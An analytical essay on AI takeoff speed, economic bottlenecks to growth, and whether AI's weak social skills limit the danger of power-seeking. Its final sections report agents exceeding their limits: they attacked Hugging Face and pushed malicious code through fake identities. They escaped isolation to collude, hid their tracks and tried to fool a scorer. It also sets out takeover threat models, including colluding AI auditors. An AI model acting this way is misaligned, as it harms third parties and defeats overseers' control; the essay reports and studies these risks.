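Paul Christiano expects weaker AI systems to transform the economy before much stronger ones exist. He argues that before anyone builds an AI that is superb at running companies, someone will build one that is fairly good at it, and people will use it to make money. He therefore expects mediocre AI managers, then decent ones, with economic growth rising as they improve. The four-year doubling of world output in his test requires growth of about 19% a year.

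Eliezer Yudkowsky expects AI to have much less effect on the world until it passes some threshold of general ability, after which it improves very quickly. He has emphasized AI redesigning itself. If he is right, AI could remain a poor manager until shortly before it was better than any person, and we could learn little from years of failed AI-run shops about how much time was left.

Byrnes also expects a sudden change, but from brain-like AI, not from language models. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that once this AI starts to look relevant, turning it into superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research. That could take two years, or no time at all if a single training run takes the AI all the way to superintelligence. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points.

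Byrnes doesn't think this requires AI to speed up its own research. By the time AI is brilliant at research, he argues, it will have a general ability to work things out that applies just as well to business. He therefore expects almost no period in which the new AI is superhuman at research but incompetent at running a shop. Today's language models might never learn to run firms competently, but we couldn't infer anything about their successors from that.

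The record to late 2026 fits parts of all three views. Language models have improved gradually at freelance work, forecasting and running a simulated vending business, and people pay for them despite their faults, much as Christiano would expect. But AI research seems to have accelerated while world growth remains far below 19% a year. If superintelligence arrived within a year, there would be no time for a four-year doubling of world output first, though there may be plenty of time if it takes another decade.

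Yudkowsky's view has not been refuted, mostly because it predicts so little about what happens before the threshold. But AI has already gained many valuable skills one at a time, including forecasting as well as top forecasters and out-arguing champion debaters. A single threshold for all these skills now looks less likely, though there could still be one for the ability to combine them and carry out a long plan.

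Byrnes has been right so far that language models can't build a large company without people. He also expected them to remain useful research tools, in the same category as search engines, but METR's results suggest they have become much more than that. We can't check his claims about the new kind of AI, because he expects it to look unimpressive until very late.

He also thinks intelligence has a simple solution that people have overlooked, and he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of another problem that might have one. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis is 17 million lines long. A formal proof is always longer than an ordinary one, and someone may yet find an elegant version, but here a lot of computation worked before anyone found a simple idea.

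### A few hard tasks can make takeoff look slow

Davidson's 2023 model separates the first tasks AI can do from the last. It includes an estimate of how much more effective compute AI needs to readily do all cognitive tasks, at the end of takeoff, than to do 20% of them, at the start. Effective compute is the computing power used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

Davidson's best guess was that AI would need 10,000 times as much effective compute at the end of takeoff as at the start. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, takeoff lasts four years. If it grows a hundredfold each year, the faster end of his range, takeoff lasts two. He put the chance of a takeoff shorter than one year at about 25%, shorter than three years at about 50%, and longer than ten years at about 20%.

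Davidson measures takeoff from when AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks to when it can do all of them, so the hardest tasks determine when takeoff ends. Suppose AI needs 100 times as much effective compute to do 95% of tasks as to do 20%, and a million times as much to do 100%. If effective compute grows tenfold each year, AI reaches 95% after two years and 100% after six. Takeoff would then last six years, though AI could do nearly all cognitive work for the last four. If the last 5% of tasks consisted of running firms and keeping alliances together, someone watching only for the end of takeoff would think most of it happened much later than it did.

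Davidson argued that some tasks might be much harder for AI than others, because AI has an advantage where training gives quick feedback, examples are plentiful, answers are easier to check than to produce, and mistakes have minor consequences. Much of AI research fits this description, while running a shop meets almost none of these conditions. Davidson therefore expected AI to automate research before the wider economy.

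Davidson's forecast depends on whether he counts AI research tasks or tasks across the economy. He gave a 50% chance that it would take less than three years to go from AI that could do 20% of economic tasks to AI that could do all of them, but only a 30% chance for the same step in AI research. He reasoned that by the time AI can do 20% of economic tasks, it will already be doing more than 20% of AI research, so progress will be faster from then on. He guessed that automating 40% of research tasks would make research about 1.8 times as fast. METR's estimate for Anthropic is close to that, though it measures test results and Davidson's figure describes research in general.

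### From brilliant researcher to competent shopkeeper

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects slow progress to name something that would let AI do impressive things but keep it short of superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of research. One candidate is the need for experience of the world. Superhuman AI researchers might be able to invent almost any learning method, but they couldn't use it to learn facts that nobody had observed yet.

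How much later social and commercial skills would arrive depends on why AI is bad at business. Suppose the problem is that today's systems learn too little from what they see. A good new employee can tell after a few deliveries which supplier to avoid. If AI researchers found a way for AI to learn as quickly from as few examples, an AI manager could read the company's old messages and start improving within weeks. The same method would work for thousands of other jobs. Social and commercial skills might then arrive only months after the research breakthrough.

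Byrnes gives the example of an AI that knows nothing about cryptocurrency, spends a day reading and experimenting with code, and then understands the subject better than any expert. For a very fast thinker, that day might feel like months or years. Learning this quickly is plausible for cryptocurrency, which has a large literature and runs on software. It is less plausible when the AI needs to know whether a particular wholesaler will keep a promise in hard times, because however fast the AI thinks, it has to wait for hard times to find out.

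Suppose that AI needs three rounds of trading to become a good shopkeeper, that each round builds on the last, and that it can judge each round only from a full year's accounts. Learning would take three years, even with a million shops running at once and the best researchers imaginable. If the researchers discovered that customers' behaviour in the first six weeks predicted the year's profit well enough, three rounds would take 18 weeks. AI researchers might excel at finding such early signs, because this is a statistical problem and companies already hold decades of sales records to search.

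However, those records mostly describe people dealing with other people. Customers, staff and competitors may behave differently towards an AI system, especially once they know its habits, and some of the information it needs would not exist until it had been running a business for a while. Somebody must also agree to let it do so with their own money before it is competent.

AI probably wouldn't take generations to master social and economic life, since an AI that learned as efficiently as a person could also pool what its copies learned. A few years seems more likely for most skills. But if AI research is moving several times faster than it used to, that is enough time for AI to change a great deal while it is still learning skills such as running a shop.

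## How much would missing skills slow economic growth?

If AI research speeds up for a few years while AI is still learning to run a shop, AI systems could become superb at most kinds of work but stay poor at a few. Economic growth in those years would depend on how much the weak skills limit the value of the strong ones. For example, a shop can't open without a lease, even if AI does its bookkeeping, adverts and stock planning for free. But an owner who no longer does the books has more time to look for premises and bargain with landlords, so they may get a lease sooner.

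### The arithmetic of bottlenecks

Economists often describe production as a set of tasks that all have to get done. How much a shortage of one task reduces output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When σ is 0, it can't at all, just as extra cups don't help a café that has run out of coffee. As σ rises towards 1, doing more of one task makes up for more of the shortage in another.

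Suppose there are many equally important tasks, with workers spread evenly among them. Let y be the amount of each task that people complete, starting at 1. Total output is

Y = (average of y^(−k))^(−1/k), where k = (1 − σ)/σ.

Because the exponent −k is negative, a task with very little output adds a large number to the average, which lowers Y, while a task with unlimited output adds zero.

Now AI makes a share s of the tasks free and unlimited, and the workers who did them move to the rest. Each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as many workers, so the average becomes

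(1 − s) × (1/(1 − s))^(−k) = (1 − s)^(1 + k).

Raising this to the power −1/k gives the new level of output:

Y = (1 − s)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

If AI takes over 90% of tasks, output rises tenfold when σ is close to 0, because ten times as many people do each remaining task. At σ = 0.5 it rises 100-fold, because the abundant output of the automated tasks also makes each of those people more productive.

If nobody changes jobs, the exponent is −σ/(1 − σ) instead. Output then rises tenfold at σ = 0.5 and hardly at all when σ is close to 0. The table shows how many times larger output becomes when σ is 0.3.

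| Share of tasks that become free | Nobody changes jobs | Workers move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| One-third | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 27 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 720 |

These figures are levels of output, and the growth rate depends on how long output takes to reach them. A tenfold rise over ten years means growth of 26% a year, but over fifty years it means less than 5%. Even in Christiano's slow takeoff, world output doubles within four years. With σ at 0.3, output doubles once AI has taken over 38% of tasks if all displaced workers move to other tasks, but AI must take over 80% if none do.

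Real economies would fall in between, since an accountant can't become a nurse in a month. The assumption of "free and unlimited" is also generous, because AI can't make more land and robots still need metal and electricity.

Social and commercial tasks may benefit unusually little from extra workers. Twenty people can't get a lease signed twenty times sooner than one person can, and if landlords and tenants both hire more negotiators, much of the extra effort cancels out. Suppose AI takes over everything except the 5% of tasks that involve running firms, bargaining and keeping allies. The formula gives a 72-fold rise in output if all workers move to those tasks and a 3.6-fold rise if none do. The lower figure is probably the better guide. At 2% growth a year, an economy would need about 65 years to grow 3.6-fold, so even an AI that never learned these skills could cause a large burst of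 growth before the remaining tasks held it back.

### How weak are the links?

Economists call the tasks that hold back the others weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) explains the idea with the space shuttle Challenger. However good its other parts were, the shuttle exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a rubber seal brittle.

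The formula follows from a model in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019). They connect the model to Baumol's cost disease. As farms became more productive, food became cheaper, but people didn't eat much more of it, so farming shrank as a share of the economy. Growth came to depend more on sectors that improve slowly. In general, it may depend on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

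In one of their examples, the economy automates the same fraction of its remaining tasks each year. Growth is steady, and workers keep earning about two-thirds of all income even as they do fewer and fewer tasks. If automated tasks are free and σ is 0.3, automating 1.4% of the remaining tasks each year gives 2% growth, while automating 11.5% gives 19%, which doubles output in four years. Cutting the share of tasks left to workers from 10% to 5% raises output by the same proportion as cutting it from 100% to 50%, so fast growth can continue only if AI keeps learning the harder tasks.

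*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), a preliminary draft, is the most detailed attempt to put numbers on weak links. Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, partly because an analysis of many studies gives about that value for substitution between machines and labour. Other recent estimates run from 0.4 to 0.7. They regard all these estimates as upper limits for σ, because the estimates include firms' ability to switch whole tasks from people to machines.

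The history of computers supports the same conclusion. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American private business has fallen since 2000, from about 4.3% to 3.0%. That share should be growing if cheap computing could easily make up for scarcity elsewhere.

When σ is this low, even very powerful technology can have small effects. Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP (the value of everything the country produces in a year). In Jones and Tonetti's model, unlimited free software would raise GDP by about 2% if σ is 0.5, and by less if σ is 0.3. In the same model, AI that took over half of all paid work, a share worth about a third of GDP, would raise GDP by 18% if σ is 0.3.

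The 18% figure leaves out any work the displaced workers do next. If they all moved into the other half of human work and did it as well as the people already there, the same model would give a rise of about 48%, still well short of a doubling.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate future growth. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy starts to improve as quickly as the computer industry has, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040 and explodes before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

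In the slower simulation, requiring people to do 3% of tasks forever makes almost no difference for 75 years, because the economy is still automating easier work for most of that time. On this view, AI's weakness at running firms would matter little to growth this century, because many other things would also be holding growth back.

The slow pace in that simulation depends on unreliable measurements. Nobody records what share of tasks machines perform, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's research tool to estimate it. The estimates rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. From these, they calculated that machines had improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If tasks had actually moved to machines half as fast, that minimum would fall to 0.1 points.

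In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) objects that a model fitted to decades of ordinary automation can't capture what is new about AI. In the model, new ideas improve work in general, but real companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, because removing those would be most profitable. If thousands of shops were finished except for unsigned leases, someone could get rich by inventing a quicker way to rent premises, with or without an AI that could negotiate. Coey admits that proposing such changes to the model is much easier than building them in.

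In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor forecasts economic growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario Charles Jones has presented, mainly because the blogger expects automation to happen sooner. The weak-links model can produce either figure, depending on how quickly AI learns the tasks it can't yet do, which the model doesn't predict.

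### Work that is hard to learn

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects a much smaller effect over the next decade. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he estimates the productivity gain by multiplying the share of tasks AI affects by the average saving on each. For example, if the affected tasks make up 5% of costs and become 13% cheaper, productivity rises by about 0.65%. His upper estimate is a total of 0.66% over ten years. Jones and Tonetti mention a reply by Aghion and Bunel, who questioned some of the inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, roughly ten times as much.

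Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% could be too high, because the early evidence comes from tasks that are easy to learn. In hard-to-learn tasks, the right decision depends on many details of the situation, and there is no objective measure of success. Checking a proof and judging a shopkeeper differ in much the same way.

Agents can now finish a week of programming work, so estimates based on earlier systems probably understate how much work AI can affect. The point about hard-to-learn tasks has held up better. Andon Labs' agents could order stock and set prices, but they struggled to decide what kind of business would make money. Which tasks are hard to learn can change, though. Forecasting an election also depends on many details, and AI has caught up with skilled forecasters at it, perhaps because the result gives a clear score.

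### Would most of the value come from research?

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett dispute the view, common among people who expect explosive growth, that it will come from AI scientists. They calculate that research and development accounted for about 0.4 percentage points of the 1.9% annual growth in American labour productivity between 1988 and 2022, or roughly 20%. About half of the growth came from giving workers more equipment and buildings. Employers also spend about 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour, so there is far more to gain from automating ordinary jobs.

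Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI could fully automate research first. Of 14 tasks that medical scientists do, they judged that only six could be done by reasoning alone. The others included handling toxic materials, preparing tissue samples and directing studies. They argue that by the time AI can do all of this, it will already have taken over a large share of ordinary work, so the public will see widespread job losses well before explosive growth begins.

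The 20% figure describes a world in which research was expensive and grew slowly, so it may be a poor guide to a world with a hundred times as many researchers. Erdil and Barnett themselves think fully automated research would add at least a few percentage points to annual growth. AI research has also sped up before AI has replaced most office workers, which isn't the order they expected, although people still direct that research.

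Erdil and Barnett's argument makes real-world competence more important for growth. A drug company's AI might design a molecule without talking to anyone, but broad automation means using AI in hotels, building firms and estate agencies, where much of the job is dealing with people. If AI stays bad at that, a large part of the value they describe would be delayed.

### Why adoption takes time

Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow economic effects even if AI learns all these skills. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they argue that AI brings benefits when people deploy it, not when developers build it, and that most obstacles to deployment lie outside the AI. Improving a model doesn't change a hospital's procedures or the law on who is liable for a mistake. They point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks of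 failing to modernise it.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan divides the development and adoption of AI into four stages: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations, laws and social norms adapt. An AI system might pass the bar exam at the first stage and still be of little use to a law firm, because exam questions differ from lawyers' daily work. Safety concerns also slow adoption, since an employer needs to know how often an agent will waste money before giving it a company card.

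The electrification of factories shows why the last stage can take decades. Many factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the belts and shafts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came after each machine had its own motor and owners could arrange the factory around the work, which often required a new building.

Radiology is a more recent example. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades. Narayanan suggests that a job may be more than the sum of its tasks, and that the expected growth isn't due to radiologists beating AI at some particular task.

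Narayanan's figures on adoption also show that widespread use can have small effects. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours. The estimated gain in labour productivity was between 0.125 and 0.875%, which implies that AI saved about a quarter of the hours in which people used it. These figures predate 2026, when agents became much more capable, so they are probably too low now. But if AI saved a quarter of the time it was used for, people would have to use it for 40% of their working hours to save 10% of the total.

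One reply is that AI workers don't need years of school, because anyone with enough chips can copy them. Coey suggests treating digital workers as a separate input that grows with investment. If their number tripled every year, as AI companies' computing power does, a digital workforce 1% as large as the human one would overtake it in a little over four years. The slow growth of the human population would then no longer limit output in any task AI could do.

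Copying an AI system helps much less with skills it lacks, because a thousand copies of a poor negotiator all negotiate poorly. Employers also have to find useful tasks for the copies, partly by reorganising work.

A second reply is that new firms do not have to wait for old ones to adapt. A start-up has no old software to replace and no managers whose jobs depend on the old way of working, so it can arrange everything around AI from its first day. If its costs are much lower, established firms will have to change quickly or lose customers. A human founder who is good with people could also supply the skills that AI lacks, while agents did most of the other work. AI's weakness at running firms would then limit growth only to the extent that such founders were scarce or could each supervise only a limited number of agents.

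New firms take time to become large, however. One that starts with 0.1% of a market and doubles its share every year needs about nine years to reach half. Change would probably be quickest in software and online services, where a firm can add customers without adding buildings. New firms can get around slow managers, but they are less able to get around slow laws. A new hospital or bank needs licences and years to build trust, and nobody can set up a rival air traffic control system over the same city.

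### Scientists with too many ideas

Scientists have adopted AI earlier than most, so their work gives an early look at what happens when only part of a job speeds up. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. They reported saving almost seven hours a week on average and spending most of that time on more research.

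This resembles the simple model, in which people move to the tasks that AI hasn't taken over. Seven hours is 17.5% of a 40-hour week. Even with σ close to 0, the formula gives 21% more output if the remaining work needs only the scientists' time.

Laboratory work also needs equipment, materials and waiting. In *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Gamble (2026) reports that nearly half of the scientists surveyed said they had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. If a laboratory can test ten ideas a week and AI helps its scientists produce twelve instead of ten, the laboratory still tests ten, and after a year 104 ideas are waiting. Science speeds up only if the laboratory gets faster or the scientists choose better ideas to test. If AI helped them pick ideas that worked one time in five instead of one in ten, the same number of experiments would yield twice as many discoveries.

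Scientists also said they needed more help checking AI's output. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to ask for clarification, checks or changes, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise.

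The time savings are the scientists' own estimates and may be optimistic. The programmers in METR's 2025 experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. Optimism is less likely to explain the backlog. The backlog comes mostly from a shortage of laboratory capacity, not of social skill, but the same thing could happen in commerce. If AI produced twelve good business plans for every ten that investors had time to consider, the backlog of plans would grow without any increase in the number of new businesses.

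### Growth as a warning sign

Bottlenecks can delay the benefits of AI without delaying the dangers. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that when everything depends on the weakest link, breaking one link can do a great deal of damage. His example is someone using an AI with superhuman programming ability to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. In the model he built with Tonetti, free and unlimited software adds only about as much to GDP as one ordinary year of growth, so anyone watching only the growth figures could easily miss the arrival of an AI that good at programming.

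In 2020, Kokotajlo made a more general argument against relying on growth figures. In his view, some AI abilities would cause a point of no return, after which people could do little about the risk, and others would raise growth. Each would take effect after its own delay, so there is no particular reason to expect the two events at the same time. He thought the point of no return could easily come first, though it might also come years after growth had risen.

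Kokotajlo offered European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Other societies would have found this very hard to reverse. But world economic growth was still close to its old trend and didn't pick up strongly until around 1850. He warned against relying much on a single analogy.

According to Kokotajlo, Christiano heard the argument and still expected growth to rise first. Christiano thought companies would develop AI products so much faster than earlier technologies that each generation could affect the economy before a much better one arrived. Companies now release new models every few months, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about organisations and laws, most customers will be several generations behind. Slow adoption would then make growth a later signal of what AI can do.

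Narayanan and Kapoor would disagree that this makes growth a misleading measure of danger, because they think AI's risks, like its benefits, come from deployment. If so, slow adoption gives people time to deal with both. But in July, agents compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure from within the company, which did not require hospitals, banks or air traffic controllers to adopt them. The damage was limited and would not have shown up in any country's growth figures.

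## Does difficulty in the real world make power-seeking less dangerous?

The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in July didn't have to win a landlord's trust or make a profit. But a break-in that does limited damage is very far from lasting control over people. To gain that control, an AI system might need the social and commercial skills that AI still lacks, unless people have already given it what it would use those skills to get.

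### What a dangerous system needs

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, names three properties that would make an AI system's power-seeking worth taking seriously. First, the system has advanced capabilities: it outperforms the best people at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. Second, it plans, choosing actions that its model of the world predicts will achieve its objectives. Third, it has strategic awareness, so it can predict about as well as a person could what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off.

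A system can be impressive without having all of these properties. The Go program AlphaGo plans, but its model of the world covers only the board. A language model that writes an excellent business plan on request isn't planning in Carlsmith's sense unless it uses the plan to choose its own actions.

Strategic awareness takes little social or economic competence. People have written about power at length, so a model can learn about it from text, and it can know that banks lend to people they trust without being able to win a banker's trust. Planning probably takes more competence, because a plan to gain lasting power might run for months among people with plans of their own, and AI systems that run shops have done badly at that. Advanced capability might take none, since Carlsmith requires only that a system be good at "some set" of powerful tasks. A system that was superb at hacking, engineering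 and research would qualify even if it couldn't run a shop at a profit.

Carlsmith uses these properties in a six-step argument about the years to 2070. First, systems with these properties become feasible to build. Second, people have strong incentives to build them. Third, it is much harder to make systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to make systems that do but still look good enough to use. Fourth, some of the systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage. Fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. Sixth, that loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the chance that all six steps hold at about 5% in 2021 and above 10% a year later.

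Weak social skills matter most when an AI system goes from causing a trillion dollars of damage to permanently taking power from humans. Malicious software alone might cause the damage. But to stay in control, a system needs electricity, spare parts and repairs for its chips, which people currently provide. It would have to persuade, pay or coerce those people, or have enough robots to replace them.

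Each of Carlsmith's probabilities assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the overall chance is their product. If social weakness halved the chance of one step, a total of 10% would fall to 5%. That would be a big improvement, but Carlsmith originally called a 5% chance "disturbingly substantive".

### Starting with nothing, or with the keys

How much skill a system needs depends on what it already has when it starts to compete with people for control.

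| Where the system starts | How it might gain control | Skill it needs with people | What people have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the economy, with no resources | Gets out of its developer's computers, then finds money and machines against everyone's opposition | Very high, unless technical skill can replace it | Built a system that improved too fast for anyone to respond |
| Inside the leading AI project | Uses the project's chips to pull far ahead of all rivals | Moderate, because the project deals with outsiders | Let one project gain a large lead |
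| Throughout the economy, running factories, payments or weapons | Turns on its owners, perhaps during a war or disaster | Fairly low | Kept deploying AI despite warnings |
| In charge of most important decisions | Doesn't have to seize anything | Almost none beyond its ordinary work | Kept handing over decisions |

The best-known version of the story in which a system starts with nothing is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Kokotajlo has described how a leading project could pull ahead, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch has described how AI-run companies could take over production. Christiano has described how people could lose control without a takeover, by letting AI systems make more and more of the decisions.

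Suppose that a system needs ten things from other people to gain control, such as money, premises and access to computers. If it has an 80% chance of getting each one, and a single refusal ends the attempt, it will succeed 11% of the time. If its owners have already given it six of the ten, it will succeed 41% of the time with the same social skills. To match that starting with none of the ten, it would need a 91% chance of getting each.

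An AI system that already orders stock and pays suppliers for ten thousand shops may not need to persuade anyone. But scenarios that require less skill from the AI usually require more mistakes from people. One bad decision may be enough if a system becomes unstoppable within weeks, while in slower scenarios people keep deploying dangerous systems for years despite a growing number of warnings.

They might do this because the systems are profitable, because a rival would gain from any pause, or because the situation looks fine. In one of Christiano's examples, the AI running a factory colludes with the AI auditing it, and they report excellent results that don't correspond to any revenue. People respond with better checks, which work until the systems learn to fool those too.

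An AI that gains power because people give it control still has to seem good at the work. People won't put a system that can't run a gift shop in charge of a supermarket chain, so AI's commercial failures slow the handover of control in commerce. They slow it much less in software and AI research, where companies already let agents do a large share of the work. That work may include writing the software that trains and monitors other AI systems.

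People also disagree about how many resources a system would need before it could defeat everyone who opposed it. By an economic standard, it might need a substantial share of the world's money, weapons or computing power. But some people have gained power after starting with far less. Hitler had almost nothing in 1920 and controlled much of Europe twenty years later. He got there through speeches, a loyal party and deals with politicians who underestimated him. His career is evidence that someone can overcome a weak starting position, but also that doing so takes social and political skills, which may be the hardest for AI.

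### People with AI helpers

Barak and Edelman doubt that an ambitious AI would win even if somebody built one, because its opponents would have AI too. They imagine a contest between a long-term AI, which pursues strategies over years, and people aided by short-term AI, which does work that people can judge as soon as it is delivered, such as a bridge design or a piece of software.

They argue that people would lose control only if two hypotheses were true. The first is that there will be powerful AI with long-term goals, which they accept for the sake of argument. The second is that in several key fields, *only* AI with long-term goals will be powerful, so a country or company limited to short-term AI would fall badly behind. They doubt the second, partly because the unpredictability of human affairs should make long-range planning less effective. They also expect engineers to be able to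 extract useful short-term parts from a long-term system, much as ideas from AlphaZero helped improve a more conventional chess program.

Short-term AI could help people defend themselves by writing software with a mathematical proof of its security, hardening existing systems, and watching other AI systems for signs of hacking. These defences would also work against human criminals, so they would be worth having even if no AI ever sought power. AI has become far better at formal proofs since Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, which makes their proposal more realistic.

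However, it would work only where people used it. If defenders secured 99.9% of 5,000 important computer systems, five would still be open to attack. A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay made a similar point about strategy, arguing that the AI has to find only one long-term plan that gives it a large advantage, while the essay's argument holds only if every such plan fails. People with AI advisers also make the decisions themselves, and an attack could be over before they agreed on a response.

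Barak and Edelman are particularly sceptical about social manipulation. They point out that an advantage in intelligence can be of little help in talking a dog out of a bone. AI's success against champion debaters shows that it is at least very good at brief written persuasion, but nobody in those experiments had to give up much.

A system might not need to persuade any particular person, though, if it could keep asking until somebody agreed. Suppose each person it approaches has a 0.1% chance of helping and a 1% chance of reporting it, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that somebody helps before anyone reports it is about 9%. If the system were ten times as persuasive, so that each person had a 1% chance of helping, the chance would be 50%. But if it took five reports before anyone noticed the pattern, even the less persuasive system would have a 38% chance. AI's social weakness protects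 people much better when they tell each other about failed attempts.

### Power that comes from other people

Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that people get their power mostly from each other rather than from individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the ocean. The Manhattan Project took about 100,000 people several years, even with the help of the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann. We therefore shouldn't expect an AI somewhat smarter than any one person to invent better weapons than a whole society can.

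An AI system would have to get what it needed from society, as people do. But AI systems can't vote, generally don't own property, and any money they earn goes to their owners. Grace also notes that people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average, so intelligence alone doesn't seem to bring people overwhelming power.

The best reply is that AI systems can form a society of their own. A developer can run thousands of copies of one system, which could divide up a project and share everything they learned. Grace accepts that AI is probably better than people at absorbing written knowledge and at coordinating. How much this matters depends on how many copies exist and how many are trying to gain power. Grace describes a possible future in which several decades pass before AI does most of the world's thinking, which would give people a lot of practice at stopping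 it. If the digital workforce tripled every year, as in the earlier example, people would have only a few years to practise.

Grace's point about trust is harder to answer, because making more copies of an AI system doesn't give it legal rights or a good reputation. Employers don't know an AI system's goals or how it will behave, so they have a reason to prefer people with good tools, even if the AI works slightly better. Banks and governments should be even more reluctant to choose the AI.

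But an AI system can use trust that other people have earned. Luna got its shop through a lease that Andon Labs signed. An agent that sends email from a company's address and pays from its account also benefits from the company's reputation. And as Grace accepts, people may employ a system despite their doubts if it is useful enough.

Grace also doubts that there is always much room to improve on what people can already do. Adverts may improve, but customers may also get better at ignoring them, and a brilliant AI prosecutor may face a brilliant AI defence lawyer. In contests like these, both sides could improve enormously without changing the results.

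That requires both sides to improve at about the same speed. A hospital may take years to approve new software and train its staff, while an agent attacking the hospital can use a new method the same day. AI could then have an advantage over many institutions until they caught up.

Grace tests the argument for AI danger by applying it to corporations. Large companies can do far more than any individual, and they pursue goals that don't exactly match everyone else's. They seek power and cause real problems, but people mostly keep them under control. One reason is that companies are made up of employees, who can refuse an order, resign or talk to a journalist. The baristas in Stockholm, for example, could decline to cook 120 eggs in a high-speed oven. People gradually lose this protection as an organisation replaces its staff with copies of one AI system.

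Grace concludes that it is reasonable to worry about AI but sees no grounds for thinking disaster is overwhelmingly likely. The points about trust and dependence on society make a takeover by an outsider with no resources look difficult, but they are less reassuring about a system that works inside a trusted company alongside thousands of copies of itself.

### Fake accounts

Two incidents in July 2026 give some evidence of how AI systems behave socially when they pursue a goal in ways nobody approved. One happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for the British government. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise on a simulated network, using seven models. In ten of the runs, agents also took unapproved action against real people or organisations on the internet.

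AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name.

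The maintainer refused. A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in a secure, isolated environment, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. The agent showed a lot of initiative, but ordinary caution was enough to stop it. AISI was less reassured, because in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on somebody being vigilant. The agents' unapproved activity began on 25 July. AISI noticed it on 28 July and then took about an hour to stop all the runs.

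The test conditions made this behaviour more likely. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible unless the agent exceeded its limits, though some agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed. AISI hasn't found similar activity outside testing.

### A message board

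In the other incident, OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking ability and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate on a shared message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

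Many of the agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They organised themselves quickly. One agent gave hundreds of assignments to others, which often passed on parts of the work. In METR's random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originally came from this coordinator. The agents developed conventions for claiming a task or telling others to stop. Some acted as recruiters, pressing agents near the end of their runs to try experiments that could ruin those agents' results but teach the group something.

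This looks much more like social competence than anything Luna or Mona has done. But the agents were cooperating with copies or close relatives of themselves, which had similar tasks and wanted the same thing. They often seemed to understand cryptic messages immediately, perhaps because they thought alike. An agent doesn't need to earn a copy's trust over many years or offer it a better deal than a rival does. The message board is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could hold together an alliance of shopkeepers.

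Despite all this organisation, the agents didn't have a good strategy. They sometimes duplicated work or fell into conflict, and METR couldn't tell how much the coordination helped them overall. The agents had found a way to work out the correct answers within hours. But they believed an automatic scorer would read their records and reject answers they had got improperly, so they spent days trying to fool it. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI wasn't using any such check, and the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

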